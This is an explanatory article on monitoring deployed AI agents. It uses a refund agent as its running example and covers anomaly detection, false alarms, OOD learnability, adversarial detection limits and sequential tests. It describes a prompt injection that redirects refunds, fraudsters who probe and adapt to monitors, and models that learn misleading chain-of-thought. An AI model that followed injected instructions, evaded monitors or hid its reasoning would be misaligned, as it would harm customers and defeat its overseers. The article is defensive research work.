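# Monitoring deployed AI agents for unfamiliar inputs, attacks and rapid capability gain

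## What monitoring a deployed AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or machinery to complete a task, with limited human supervision. Most agents now in use combine a large language model, a program that learns from text to produce text, with software that carries out the model's written instructions, such as sending an email, running a search or moving money. Monitoring an agent means watching it while it works so that people or other software can intervene when it meets untested conditions or behaves in unapproved ways. The methods come largely from older fields, especially detecting break-ins on computer networks and safety engineering for self-driving cars, drones and robots.

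Definitions of "agent" differ. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines an agent as a system that uses tools and interacts with its environment "to pursue goals with little to no human oversight". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, applies four tests instead of choosing a definition. An agent must do most of its work without continuous user input (autonomy), break a high-level goal into steps (goal complexity), change things in the world rather than just converse (environmental interaction), and handle vague instructions and new tasks (generality). Thirteen of the products are enterprise workflow agents, which automate routine business tasks.

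Suppose a mail-order company runs an agent of that type. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds through a payment tool. The company tested it on several thousand old emails and approved it for refunds of up to 200 euros. Deployment means putting the agent into operational use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), treats deployment as beginning with "at least partial working operation", so a trial on a tenth of the incoming mail already counts.

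Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any measurement after that point, including checks on legal compliance and on effects on society. In the narrower sense used here, a monitor is a process that computes a score from observations of a running system and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It looks for deviations from the conditions or behaviour present when the company tested and approved the system. This requires a record of that baseline, which is often missing. Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted agreed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. An agent's baseline is also a range, because the same agent may do the same task differently on two occasions.

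### How the refund agent can deviate

A wholesaler sends a return form in a layout that appeared in none of the test emails, with the order total where other forms put the refund amount. This is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike those the system met in training and testing. The agent may handle it correctly, or it may refund an entire order because of one broken cup, and its output may show no sign of uncertainty. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of monitors for machine vision, that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. They also object to equating unfamiliar inputs with dangerous ones, because many OOD inputs do no harm and some familiar inputs produce errors. If half the mail starts arriving in the wholesaler's layout, the company faces a distribution shift, a lasting change in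 the whole stream of inputs or outcomes. Setting aside one odd email no longer helps, and the company has to test the agent again.

Another email looks like an ordinary complaint about a late parcel, but it contains hidden instructions for the agent to pay the refund to a stranger. Instructions hidden in material that an agent reads are called a prompt injection. This is one kind of adversarial input, which is any input made to cause a wrong or forbidden result. A jailbreak is another kind, in which the user seeks output that the model was trained to refuse. Unlike an unfamiliar form, which is odd by accident, an injection comes from someone with good reason to make the email look normal. Ferreira and colleagues therefore expect adversarial inputs to fool general-purpose monitors, and recommend specific ones.

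Then the IT department connects the agent to the accounting system so that it can look up invoices. The connection also lets it change suppliers' bank details and approve payments. The emails are still ordinary and nobody is attacking the agent, but the company approved a much weaker system than the one it now uses. This is a rapid capability gain, meaning a rise in what an agent can do that is fast enough to outdate its last safety assessment. A vendor can cause the same thing by replacing the underlying model with a stronger one, even if the company changes nothing. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of methods for validating agents, lists changes in tool versions and in the formats tools accept among the things to watch at run time, along with drift in the agent's memory and shifts in its workload.

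### Where a monitor can look

A monitor can check the agent's inputs, its model's internal state, its actions, or the outcomes in the world. Each deviation at the mail-order company would be easier to detect in some of these than in others.

| Deviation | Inputs | Internal state | Actions | Outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar form | Layout unlike any test email | Numerical pattern far from those of known forms | Perhaps repeated look-ups, perhaps nothing odd | Refund larger than the price of the item |
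| Hidden instructions | Text that resembles known injections, if the author was careless | Possibly a pattern typical of injected commands | Payment to an account that is not on the order | Complaint from a customer who got no money |
| New tool | No change | Little change on ordinary tasks | First calls to the accounting system | Wrong bank details at the next audit |

Input checks give the earliest warning and need no access to the model. But according to Ferreira and colleagues, a monitor that never inspects the model has trouble predicting which inputs the model will get wrong. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical state rather than its text, gets closer to the source of the error. However, a neural network computes in many successive layers, and the survey found no agreement on which to read; different choices did best on different data. Many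 models also write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This is easier to read than numbers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it can be unreliable, and that a model whose training rewards harmless-looking reasoning can learn to produce misleading reasoning.

Actions matter more for agents than for chatbots. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that many failures don't show in the final answer but are clear in the trajectory, the step-by-step record of what the agent did. It recommends alerts on unusual sequences of tool calls and on steps that fail repeatedly. The record may be incomplete, however. If the refund agent writes and runs a small script, the log may show one step even though the script performed twenty. *AgentSpy* (2026) therefore describes a tool that observes execution from outside the agent's process,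 where such scripts remain visible.

Outcomes show conclusively whether anything went wrong, but they come last. A complaint about a missing refund may take three weeks to arrive, which lengthens the detection delay, the time or number of events between the start of a deviation and the alarm. Often nobody establishes the correct answer for a case, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable reference data among the main barriers to monitoring.

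### From signal to response

A monitor follows the same steps whatever it monitors. It starts with a signal, such as the list of tool calls in one session, where a session is one email and everything the agent does about it. It then computes a score from that signal, for example how improbable the sequence of calls is given last month's sessions. If the score is above a threshold the company has set, the monitor raises an alarm, which leads to a response.

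The choice of threshold is a trade-off between missed deviations and false alarms. The detection rate is the share of real deviations that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, until the monitor flags everything and both reach 100%. Some designs use two thresholds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's family of models, an activation probe decides cases with clearly high or low scores and passes the rest to a slower and more expensive language model.

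After a monitor detects an error, *TrajAD* (2026) has the agent halt before its next step and roll back to the step where the error occurred, instead of restarting the whole task. Rolling back works for a draft email but much less well for a payment that has left the bank, so some companies prepare a fallback, a simpler or more restricted mode that the system switches to after an alarm. Others have prepared little, and one participant in the NIST workshops called it "unclear" what the plan is once a monitor has detected an anomaly.

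### Unusual behaviour and known trouble

There are two basic ways to compute the score. Anomaly detection flags whatever does not fit a description of normal behaviour, while signature detection flags whatever matches a description of known problems. Axelsson (1999) made much the same distinction for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the term "policy detection" for rules that specify in advance which behaviour is undesirable.

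For the refund agent, a signature could be a phrase from earlier injections, or a rule against paying any account that is not on the order. These checks are quick, and each alarm shows which signature matched. They miss anything nobody has described yet, so they let through the wholesaler's form, as well as a newly worded injection if the payment breaks no rule. As Axelsson pointed out, broader patterns catch more variants but raise more false alarms. There can be enough false alarms to make the monitor unusable. A pattern-based monitor in *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of misbehaving agents, caught 86% of the bad cases but also flagged 78% of the good ones.

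Anomaly detection can in principle catch kinds of problems that have never occurred before. *Skynet* (2026) represents the steps of a multi-agent task as a graph, trains only on harmless examples, and achieves high detection rates on three public benchmarks with under 1% false alarms. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found standard anomaly detection techniques inadequate for agents' plans because they ignore context and the order of steps. For example, looking up an order and then refunding it is routine, but refunding it before looking it up is suspicious.

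Anomaly detection misses problems that look normal. An injected instruction that produces a 40-euro refund to a plausible account may fit last month's pattern. Anomaly detection also flags harmless novelty, such as the first email in Finnish, and it depends on someone keeping the description of normal up to date. After the IT department adds its new tool, every session that uses the tool is an anomaly. If staff silence the alarms by adding those sessions to the baseline, the monitor will then treat the untested capability as normal.

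### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the agent handles 1,000,000 sessions in a year and 100 of them deviate. That proportion, 1 in 10,000, is the base rate. The company's monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It flags 95 of the 100 deviations. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 normal sessions, or about 5,000 false alarms, so under 2% of the alarms are real.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of agents' trajectories, uses the general formula. With base rate π, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

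$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The ratio of real alarms to false ones is π/(1 − π) times d/f. The first factor, 1 to 9,999 here, depends on how common real events are, which the monitor cannot change. The monitor affects only the second factor, which is 190 here. A perfect detection rate would raise it only to 200, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would double it.

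Axelsson made this argument about intrusions into a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, assuming that 20 of those records come from attacks. Even if the detector misses nothing, two thirds of its alarms are real only if its false-alarm rate is about 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, only around 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that the officer on duty would have stopped paying attention to them. The refund company would have a similar problem, because reviewing its 5,095 alarms at five minutes each would take about 425 hours.

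Benchmark figures also do not carry over to daily use, because the base rate is different. The best monitor in *StepShield* detects 95.4% of misbehaving agents with 5.6% false alarms. In the benchmark's test set, where 8.1% of cases are bad, about 60% of its alarms are real. At the refund agent's base rate, only about one in 590 would be. Overall accuracy, the share of sessions that a monitor classifies correctly, does not reveal this problem. The company's monitor classifies about 99.5% of sessions correctly, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.99% correctly.

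The number of false alarms also depends on whether the 0.5% rate applies to each session or each step. If it applies to each step, and a session has 20 steps whose errors are independent, about 9.5% of normal sessions will trigger at least one alarm, or around 95,000 sessions a year.

A common remedy is a second check that examines only what the first has flagged. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, 85 or 86 of the 95 real alarms remain, along with about 50 of the 5,000 false ones, and the share of real alarms rises to about 63%. However, the system now misses 14 or 15 of the 100 deviations instead of 5. Because the second check handles so few cases, it can be slow and use a lot of compute. AI companies build cascades on this principle. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic in which a first stage that uses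 little compute screens all traffic and, in one version, passes on about 10%.

The 63% figure assumes that the two checks err independently. Multiplying their error rates is valid only if a normal session wrongly flagged by the first check is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. If the second check repeats the first one's mistake on just a tenth of the 5,000 false alarms and judges the rest as well as before, about 545 false alarms survive instead of 50, and the share of real ones drops from 63% to about 14%. *Agentic Security* (2026), an analysis of AI tools for security testing, considers the extreme case, in which the second check always copies the first one's errors and adds nothing. It calls two prompts to the same underlying model "one detector with extra latency". A language model that reads the email, followed by a rule about bank accounts, is a better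 pair than two language models of the same family.

These calculations assume that the base rate is known, but in practice it rarely is. Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective. The refund company cannot use its alarm count as an estimate, because it would count 5,095 alarms and overstate its deviations about 51-fold. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) corrects for the same problem in content moderation by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of cases flagged, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. When events are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly distort this estimate. If the company believes the rate is 0.49% when it is really 0.50%, it will estimate about 206 deviations instead of 100. Carefully reviewing randomly chosen sessions avoids that error, but if 1 in 10,000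 sessions contains a deviation, a sample of 10,000 would contain only one on average.

### What AUROC leaves out

Research papers usually summarise a monitor's performance in a single number, AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold or on the base rate. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen deviation scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

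AUROC is useful for comparing scoring methods because it does not depend on how common deviations are. For the same reason, it does not show whether a company's alarms will be worth reading. The refund company's monitor gives false alarms 98 times in 100, yet joining its single operating point to the two ends of the ROC curve with straight lines already gives an area of 0.97, a very high score. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that spot fabricated citations, makes the same distinction. Its ranking of the tools by detection and false-alarm rates stays the same whatever the base rate, but when 2% of citations are fabricated, about 24 of every 25 citations flagged by one of the tested models are genuine.

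AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose one monitor scores 80% of deviations above every normal session and cannot tell the other 20% from normal sessions, while another scores every deviation above 90% of normal sessions and below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. In the refund company's year, the first finds 80 deviations with practically no false alarms, while the second flags almost 100,000 normal sessions before it finds any. For rare deviations, the far left of the curve is the part that matters, so the detection rate at a false-alarm rate the company can handle, such as 0.1% or 0.01%, is more informative than AUROC.

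## Mathematical results on what a monitor can detect

A probability model is a natural way to describe normal behaviour for anomaly detection. The refund company could train one on last year's emails and flag every new email to which the model assigns a low probability. This works well for simple data, such as the number of emails per hour, but it can fail badly for data that takes hundreds or thousands of numbers to describe, such as emails, images or a neural network's internal state.

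### Why flagging improbable inputs fails

A monitor that flags inputs with low probability density can miss extremely unusual ones, as the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) shows. In one dimension, most samples lie near the centre, where the density is highest. If 1,000 independent samples are used as the coordinates of a single point in 1,000 dimensions, each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squares add up to about 1,000 and the point lies about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the centre. More than 99% of such points lie at a distance between 29 and 34. The density is still highest at the centre, about 10²¹⁷ times as high as at a distance of 31.6. But density is probability per unit of volume, and there is so little volume near the centre that practically no samples fall there. The monitor would still rate a point at the centre as the most normal of all.

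Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found a similar failure in generative models, neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the new CIFAR-10 images 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit is a factor of two in density. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and two other types of generative model failed in the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

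Researchers disagree about the cause of these failures. A follow-up by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), attributed them to the geometry of the Gaussian example. It proposed flagging a batch of inputs if its average likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. This caught several of the earlier failures, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) objects that the idea is hard to extend beyond simple distributions. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes another explanation, in which low-level features shared by many datasets dominate the likelihood and the content of the picture hardly affects it.

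A more accurate model does not necessarily help. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that density depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose orders at the mail-order company have a median value of 40 euros, and the natural logarithm of the value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a monitor measures orders in euros, the density at 2 euros is about four times the density at 200. If it measures the logarithm, which contains the same information, the density at 200 euros is about 24 times the density at 2. A monitor that treats low density as strange would therefore rank the 200-euro order as stranger in the first case and the 2-euro order as stranger in the second, even with a perfect model in both.

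*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a case in which steadily degrading a model of the familiar data steadily improved its detection of OOD inputs. Likelihood-based detection can still work, depending on what is measured. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) calculated likelihoods from the internal representations of an already trained network instead of from pixels, and matched the best existing methods.

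### When OOD detection is learnable

These failures could mean only that nobody has found the right score yet. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, examined whether any method could succeed. Their paper extends one from 2022 called *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*

In this setting, a learner receives n examples of familiar inputs, say emails sorted into K types, and no examples of unfamiliar ones. At test time, an unknown proportion of the inputs is unfamiliar. The learner must sort the familiar inputs correctly and put everything else into an extra class. It chooses its rule from a fixed set of candidate functions, such as all neural networks of a certain design. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable if some method's expected error approaches that of the best candidate as n grows, at the same rate for every combination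 of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

Fang and colleagues prove that this requires a "linear condition". Let α be the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, and let R^in(h) and R^out(h) be the errors of a candidate h on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Then for every α,

$$\inf_h\big[(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\big]=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

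where inf means the lowest error that any candidate can achieve or approach. In words, a single function must do as well on the mixture as two specialists would do on the two parts.

The condition can fail when the two kinds of input overlap. Suppose regular customers and an unknown new source sometimes send identical emails. A function can accept all the customers' emails or flag all the new source's emails, but it can't do both. Whether it is better to accept or flag the shared emails depends on how common the new source is, which can't be learned from the training data. If every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is possible, OOD detection is therefore not learnable with any non-trivial set of candidate functions.

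Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, they can interleave in patterns too complicated for the available functions to separate. The flexibility of a set of functions is measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions can divide into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning works. Fang and colleagues prove that it does not guarantee OOD detection, even without overlap. Detection is not learnable if the available functions have a finite VC dimension, can accept unlimited numbers of inputs as familiar, and between them can flag any given input as unfamiliar. Similar negative results hold for AUROC.

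OOD detection is also learnable in some cases. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, a sufficiently large neural network can learn it. If the number of possible familiar distributions is limited, detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, one function can be nearly optimal on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them, a condition Fang and colleagues call compatibility. Given suitable candidate functions, detection is also learnable when a minimum distance separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, as with photographs and handwritten digits. When the two are similar, negative results may apply, and there is still no full theory. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

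These theorems describe what happens as the training data grow without limit, so both the positive and the negative results are less relevant to the refund company. Emails of up to 1,000 characters form a finite set, but with 100 possible characters there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ of them, so the set's finiteness is little practical help. The negative results use a standard that requires one guarantee to cover a very wide range of cases. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker standard, under which the amount of data needed can differ from case to case, and several of the negative results become positive.

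### Why strong claims about detecting attacks are suspect

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) considers attackers who can change an input by a limited amount without changing its correct label, for example by slightly altering a photograph. A classifier is robust at distance ε if it correctly labels the original and every altered version within that distance. A detector's task seems easier because it may reject altered versions instead of labelling them, though it must still accept the original and label it correctly.

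Tramèr proves that any detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, with no more errors. The new classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for a point the detector accepts, and returns that point's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a photograph by at most ε/2. The search is sure to find an image the detector accepts, because the original photograph is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered photograph, and therefore at most ε from the original. Within that distance the detector rejects every image the classifier mislabels, so the classifier's label for the image found is correct. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, so a code that can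 detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

For a neural network, the search could take impossibly long, so the construction is not a practical defence. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power, so even a very slow one with much better accuracy would be a surprise. Researchers can therefore check a claim about a detector by comparing the classifier it implies with the best known classifier. One published detector claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier at the time reached 30%.

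Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known. One was claimed to handle changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. The theorem does not rule out such claims, since the detectors' developers could have made a breakthrough without noticing. More likely, most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Other researchers later broke many of them. Results for systems with mathematically proven robustness fitted the theorem closely. A classifier had 39% guaranteed accuracy at one distance, and a detector had 37% at twice that distance.

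The theorem requires a proper distance between inputs, so it is more useful for a robot's camera than for an agent that reads emails. Counting changed characters gives a distance between two emails, but a prompt injection can add whole sentences and still be easy for a person to recognise. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a good injection detector can exist.

### Watching outcomes over time

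A distribution shift may be invisible in any single email, but it can show up in the results. Suppose an employee of the refund company checks a random sample of finished sessions, and the company wants an alarm if more than 1% of all sessions end in a wrong refund. A standard statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the company runs it only once. If the company repeats the test on new data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

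One solution is the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a score S, which starts at 0 and changes with each outcome x:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right)$$

Here p₀ is the probability of the outcome under normal conditions, and p₁ is its probability after the change that the company fears. The alarm sounds when the score S reaches a threshold. If the normal failure rate is 1% and the feared rate is 5%, each failure adds ln 5, about 1.61, and each success subtracts about 0.04. Because the score cannot fall below 0, a long run of successes can't produce a negative score that would delay a later alarm. If monitoring continues indefinitely, CUSUM eventually raises a false alarm even if nothing changes, so its users choose the threshold to get an acceptable average time until a false alarm, called the average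 run length.

Betting-based tests can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the company looks at the results. Statisticians call these tests anytime-valid. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes the score as the wealth of a player who starts with 1 euro and bets against the claim that all is well, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the chance that the player's wealth ever reaches 1/α euros is at most α. This bound follows from Ville's inequality, which *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) uses for this purpose.

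For the refund company, each failure could multiply the score by 5 and each success by 95/99, or about 0.96. If exactly 1% of refunds are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 95/99 = 1, so the game is fair. If fewer are wrong, the player loses on average. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at a score of 20 then has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely. (The exact fraction matters slightly, because a multiplier of 0.96 would tilt the game in the player's favour.)

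If the true failure rate is 5%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by 0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(95/99), or about 0.041, per outcome. Dividing ln 20 by this gives an estimate of about 73 checked outcomes before the alarm. The true average is closer to 88, because the score rises in large jumps and usually overshoots 20.

The size of the bet determines which failure rates the test can detect. This score grows on average only if the failure rate is above about 2.5%, so at 2%, double the permitted rate, the alarm may never sound. A more cautious bet, which multiplies the score by 2 for a failure and by 98/99 for a success, would detect a 2% rate after roughly 770 outcomes. However, it would take about 120 outcomes to detect a 5% rate, instead of 73 with the larger bet.

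A long period with few failures also delays the alarm. If the company checks 1,000 outcomes at a failure rate of 1% and the rate then jumps to 5%, the original test has lost so much wealth that it needs about 670 more outcomes to raise an alarm. Starting new tests regularly reduces this delay, but each new test adds another chance of a false alarm.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) developed anytime-valid monitoring for machine learning models. They object to monitors that raise an alarm at any change in the data, because many shifts do no harm. If customers start writing shorter emails and the agent handles them just as well, nobody needs to intervene. Their method therefore tracks the model's risk, which is its expected loss. For example, the loss could be 1 for a wrong refund and 0 for a correct one.

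Before deployment, the company uses checked test cases to calculate an upper confidence bound U on the normal risk. After each checked outcome in deployment, it calculates a lower confidence bound L on the average risk since deployment began. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where ε_tol is the increase that the company is willing to tolerate. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, with a chosen probability, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed limit. The method works for gradual as well as sudden shifts and needs no assumptions about their form. It does assume that outcomes are independent, that losses have a maximum, and that somebody eventually finds out the correct answers.

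Averaging the failure rate over all sessions since deployment can hide a recent deterioration. If the first 1,000 sessions have a 1% failure rate and later ones have 5%, the average takes another 1,000 sessions to reach 3%. A monitor designed to detect when the rate changed can avoid this. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected detection delay that is shorter for larger increases in average loss.

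### Scarce labels and language models

Checking outcomes takes time, so the company may know the correct answer for only a few sessions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to judge the rest and correct its bias with the few human judgements. Suppose the second model judges 3% of many unchecked refunds to be wrong. On 100 other refunds, an employee finds 4 errors and the model finds 2. The company adds the difference of 2 percentage points to the model's 3% and gets an estimate of 5%. This estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, but a good model makes it more precise, so alarms can come earlier.

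In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions. Each time step supplied one question with a known answer and 15 without. From step 200 onwards, they added questions that the model could not answer, and the average risk since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. A monitor that used only the known answers raised an alarm at step 530. Their method, which also used a second model, raised one at around step 500, or at about step 450 when the second model was GPT-4.1. The gains are modest, and the default settings in the experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which a company might find too high.

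Two papers combine the same idea with betting-based tests. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) includes a version that chooses which cases a person should label. In *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025), a test on forest data detected excessive risk much faster than one that used only the labelled cases. All these methods depend on how the company selects cases for checking. If it checks only sessions that customers complain about, the correction applies only to those sessions, not to the agent's work as a whole.

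Companies also need to stop a language model during a bad session, before the outcome is known. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor that scores each step of a model's output and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold on earlier sessions that people or other models have already labelled as safe or unsafe. If k of n safe sessions would trigger an alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

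$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\leq\varepsilon$$

where ε is the highest false-alarm rate the company will accept. The method picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies this condition. Because it counts whole sessions, false alarms don't accumulate unnoticed over the steps of a long one. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration sessions, and a stricter version, which holds with a chosen level of confidence, typically needs more data.

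The formula also gives the minimum amount of labelled data needed for a low false-alarm rate. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 safe sessions, and with exactly 999 the company cannot allow any false alarms among them. A rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that statisticians had worked out such minimum sample sizes before anyone monitored language models.

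Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematical reasoning and on conversations with harmful requests. The false-alarm rates stayed within their limits. On the mathematics problems, the monitor typically flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. More complicated monitors caught more of the wrong solutions but took longer, and one of them exceeded its false-alarm limit in some tests.

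A monitor can meet a guaranteed false-alarm rate without detecting harmful outputs reliably, since even random scores could satisfy the guarantee. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset with a specially trained scoring model, but fewer than 80% in another with a general-purpose one. On the mathematics problems, with a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, its detection rate was over 90% when it used a separate scoring model, but only about 50% when it used the language model's own confidence in its words.

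### Guarantees for the whole system

Some proposals try to control an agent's risk as well as detect problems. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes a system that monitors an AI system's inputs and actions and estimates the risk from its data, hardware and models. Each has a risk budget, and when an estimate gets too high, CENTRY can restrict or reconfigure that part. It aims to keep all three risks within their budgets for a given number of future steps, with probability at least 1 − δ.

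Banerjee and Raju call this an objective, "not an unconditional property of an arbitrary monitoring system". They make eight assumptions, including that CENTRY can observe every action, that risks change more slowly than the agent's interactions, and that there is some way to intervene. Their guarantees also require that interventions are effective and that estimates are calibrated, meaning that when CENTRY predicts a 5% chance of exceeding a budget, the budget is exceeded about 5% of the time.

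At the refund company, several of these conditions may not hold. When the IT department connects the agent to the accounting system, the risk changes within minutes. The agent's log may not show every action. External tools are not one of the three basic sources of risk, although Banerjee and Raju allow for adding more. Calibration is even harder because CENTRY never observes the risks directly. The company would have to compare CENTRY's estimates with actual harm, and serious harm is rare.

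The paper also works through an illustrative example, which can explain how the parts fit together, but the company would need evidence from its own agent before relying on the guarantee.

### People who adapt to the monitor

Customers change their habits for reasons unrelated to the monitor, but a fraudster may send many emails, see which refunds go through and adjust the next attempt. This affects some guarantees more than others.

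Schirmer and colleagues assume that calibration sessions and later sessions come from the same distribution. Their limit on false alarms depends only on safe sessions, so it still holds when a fraudster changes tactics. But a company that sets their limit on missed detections using last month's attacks cannot rely on it for new ones. The positive results on OOD detection have a similar weakness, because they are strongest when unfamiliar inputs lie far from familiar ones, and a fraudster will try to stay close to familiar inputs.

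Betting-based tests work better against people who adapt. In the refund example, the 5% limit on false alarms holds as long as each newly checked outcome has at most a 1% chance of being a failure, whatever happened before, so the outcomes don't have to be independent. But a fraudster who obtains one refund in every 500 keeps the failure rate at 0.2%, which is below the 1% the test allows. The employee who checks the outcomes must also recognise the fraud.

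Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that their requirement of a maximum loss may be unrealistic for financial losses. As long as the agent can refund at most 200 euros, each loss has a clear limit. Once it can approve payments to suppliers, one fraudulent transfer could cost more than a thousand wrong refunds. A monitor that only counts failures would give that transfer the same weight as one small mistaken refund.

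## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs and unusual behaviour

The learnability theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but a detector may still work well on the kinds that occur in practice. Most experiments follow one design. Researchers train a classifier, a neural network that sorts inputs into types, on one dataset, such as the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They then mix CIFAR-10 photographs left out of training with images from another dataset, such as the house numbers, and a detector scores every image for unfamiliarity. Since the researchers know where each image came from, they can calculate how well the scores separate the two groups. They usually report AUROC, often together with the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate such as 95%.

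### Three common scores

Suppose the refund company has a small network that sorts emails into refund requests, delivery complaints and product questions. For each email the network computes three raw scores z, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published what became the standard baseline, the maximum softmax probability:

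$$\text{MSP}(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The monitor raises an alarm when this probability is too low. Logits of 8, 2 and 1 give 99.7%, so the email passes. Logits of 3, −3 and −4 also give 99.7%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But every logit is 5 lower in the second case, which may mean that the email has few features of any of the types.

The energy score, which dates from 2020, keeps that information:

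$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

It comes to about −8 for the first email and −3 for the second, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar input.

A method from 2018 ignores the logits and uses the network's features, the numbers in one of its inner layers. It measures the Mahalanobis distance, here in squared form, from the email to the nearest type:

$$M(x)=\min_k\,(f(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_k)$$

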